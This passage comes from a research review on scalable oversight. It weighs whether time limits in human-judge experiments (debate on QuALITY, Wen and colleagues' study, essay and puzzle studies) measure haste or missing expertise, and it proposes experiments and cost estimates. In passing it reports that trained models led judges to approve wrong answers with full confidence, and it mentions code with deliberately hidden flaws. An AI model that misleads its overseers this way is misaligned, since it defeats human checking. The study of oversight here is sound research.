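With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays, but with 30 minutes they wrote the worst. The effect of when people had the chatbot depended significantly on the time limit, but the evidence for individual comparisons is weaker. At ten minutes, people with early or continuous access wrote significantly better essays than those with late access, but not than those with no access. At 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly.

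People who started with the chatbot gained little from the extra 20 minutes. Between the shorter and longer time limits, the number of valid arguments people made that the chatbot had not also given them rose by 0.28 with early access and 0.07 with continuous access, compared with 1.80 with late access and 2.10 with no access. Early help may therefore have made people faster but lowered the level they could reach with plenty of time. A time-limited experiment would show only the gain in speed.

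Writing an essay differs from judging an answer, and the results on the measures closest to judging did not reverse between the two time limits. After the essay, participants decided whether eight statements about the documents were right or wrong. The timing of chatbot access made no significant difference at either limit. Participants also rated each document's trustworthiness. With 30 minutes, people who had never had the chatbot rated 44.3% of documents correctly, against 34.0% for those who had it throughout. With ten minutes, the figures were 35.3% and 28.3%, but that difference was not significant.

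### The earlier results, read both ways

The simplest evidence that a time limit measures haste is the speed-reader whom Bowman and colleagues excluded. A five-minute limit barely weakened this judge. But this was one person, who may have cheated, and other handicaps also fail to weaken some people, such as the trivia expert who answered the untimed exam questions.

Judges' results under the time limit may also have depended on a third thing, their skill at searching. Parrish and colleagues found that judges who did well with only the passage also tended to do well when they had quotations and arguments (a correlation of 0.43). They suspected that some people were better at choosing which words to search for. Lacking that skill is different from lacking time, but the skill would be of little use in checking a proof.

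Bowman's QuALITY judges used the model to find quotes in passages they could understand once they saw them, which supports the objection that the time limit measures haste. The untimed exam questions provide evidence against it, because there the same model supplied facts that judges lacked, and judges recovered almost as much of the gap as on the timed reading questions. The comparison is inconclusive because the questions and judges differed, and some of the exam judges' gain came from trusting facts they could not check.

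Debates with a timer did not help judges, while later debates without one did. If the timer kept judges from using the arguments, time limits could make a method that helps judges understand look useless. But the debates also differed in other ways. Carro and colleagues mention the length of the debates and who could see the text in their summary of this research, but not the timers.

A survey of the timed judges gives another reason to doubt that lack of time was the problem. Judges who reported reading the quotations were significantly more accurate than those who did not, but those who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them. If lack of time had been the only obstacle, reading the arguments should have helped. Still, the survey relied on judges' own accounts of what they read, and those who read the arguments may not have had time to weigh them.

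Carro and colleagues provide the best evidence that debate can help judges who are not rushed. Their judges had no short deadline and no hidden text, and still became more accurate after a debate. But the judges lacked specific knowledge that the debaters could state in a sentence, so this result does not show that debate helps people follow reasoning beyond their ability. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If that holds generally, a time limit could make debate look useful just by making an able judge worse at this than the debaters.

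The readers in Wen and colleagues' study used all of their three minutes, which suggests that they would have caught more errors with more time. But after the model's training, they marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence, which suggests otherwise, because people who know they have run out of time should be unsure. The programmers, who had a harder task, mostly raised their ratings to 75%. Neither pattern settles the question, because the payment scheme discouraged judges from answering 50%, and Wen and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities. A confident reader might also have changed their mind after reading the rest of the story.

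### Experiments that would tell them apart

The most direct test would vary time and expertise together. Experts and non-experts would judge the same answers, with a short limit or none, and with or without help. The two kinds of help should then leave different traces:

| Judge | Gain from help that only saves time | Gain from help that supplies understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, short limit | Large | Small |
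| Expert, no limit | None | None |
| Non-expert, short limit | Small | Moderate |
| Non-expert, no limit | None | Large |

A QuALITY experiment with the story on screen covers only the top half of this table, because ordinary adults already have the expertise to understand the stories. The table's predictions are simplified, since real help usually does some of both. But the bottom row is closest to the situation that scalable oversight is meant for, so a method that gains nothing there fails the most important test.

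No published experiment on people judging AI answers appears to have varied both time and expertise in this way. GPQA compared experts with non-experts but did not vary the time. Rosbach and colleagues varied time and recorded experience, but all 28 of their participants were trained, so no group lacked the ability to do the task. Wen and colleagues left testing judges of differing ability to future work.

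An easier test is to lift the limit and see which mistakes remain. After one kind of model training, Wen's readers approved 65% of the wrong answers in three minutes. If they still approved 20% with an hour each, about 45 points of the error rate would be due to haste. The remaining 20 would need another explanation, such as missing ability, a misleading argument or a doubtful answer key. Researchers could then see whether AI help corrected the mistakes that more time would have fixed anyway, or the others.

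The same people should not simply continue after their first answer, because they may defend it. Switching them between timed and untimed questions is also a problem, because the effect of a timer can persist. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and once they had worked with a timer, they stayed fast without one. Separate groups of judges avoid this carryover but require recruiting more people. Nobody seems to have run this test on a model's wrong answers.

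Researchers could also test whether the ranking of oversight methods stays the same as the limit changes. If debate beats consultancy at two minutes, at 20 minutes and with no limit, it matters less whether the two-minute judges were merely hurried, because their results still identify the better method. The limits in the pilot by Parrish and colleagues were too close together to test this. The essay experiment covered a wider range, and its results suggest that rankings can reverse, though it compared when participants could use one chatbot rather than methods of judging. In the puzzle experiment, the accuracy of the AI-assisted groups stayed similar with and without timers, but early recommendations were the fastest option only with timers.

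Detecting a change in ranking takes far more data than detecting a difference between two methods. The rule of thumb that gave 1,600 judgements at each of two time limits gives about 3,100 for each combination of method and limit if the aim is to detect a five-point change in one method's lead. With two methods and two limits, that is some 12,500 judgements in all. Detecting a 15-point change would take only about 1,400 in all. With limits of five and thirty minutes and pay of $20 an hour, these would cost about $8,200, so an ordinary research budget should be enough to detect a large reversal.

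Shlegeris suggested studying how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources spent on it, especially in checking code for deliberately hidden flaws. He also wanted researchers to imagine people who can label a few cases, slowly and at great expense, rather than none. An experiment could model this by giving each judge two hours to divide among 40 programs as they like, instead of three minutes for each. The 20-minute puzzle session comes closest to this design, but its judges solved puzzles with an adviser rather than looking for errors in an AI's work.
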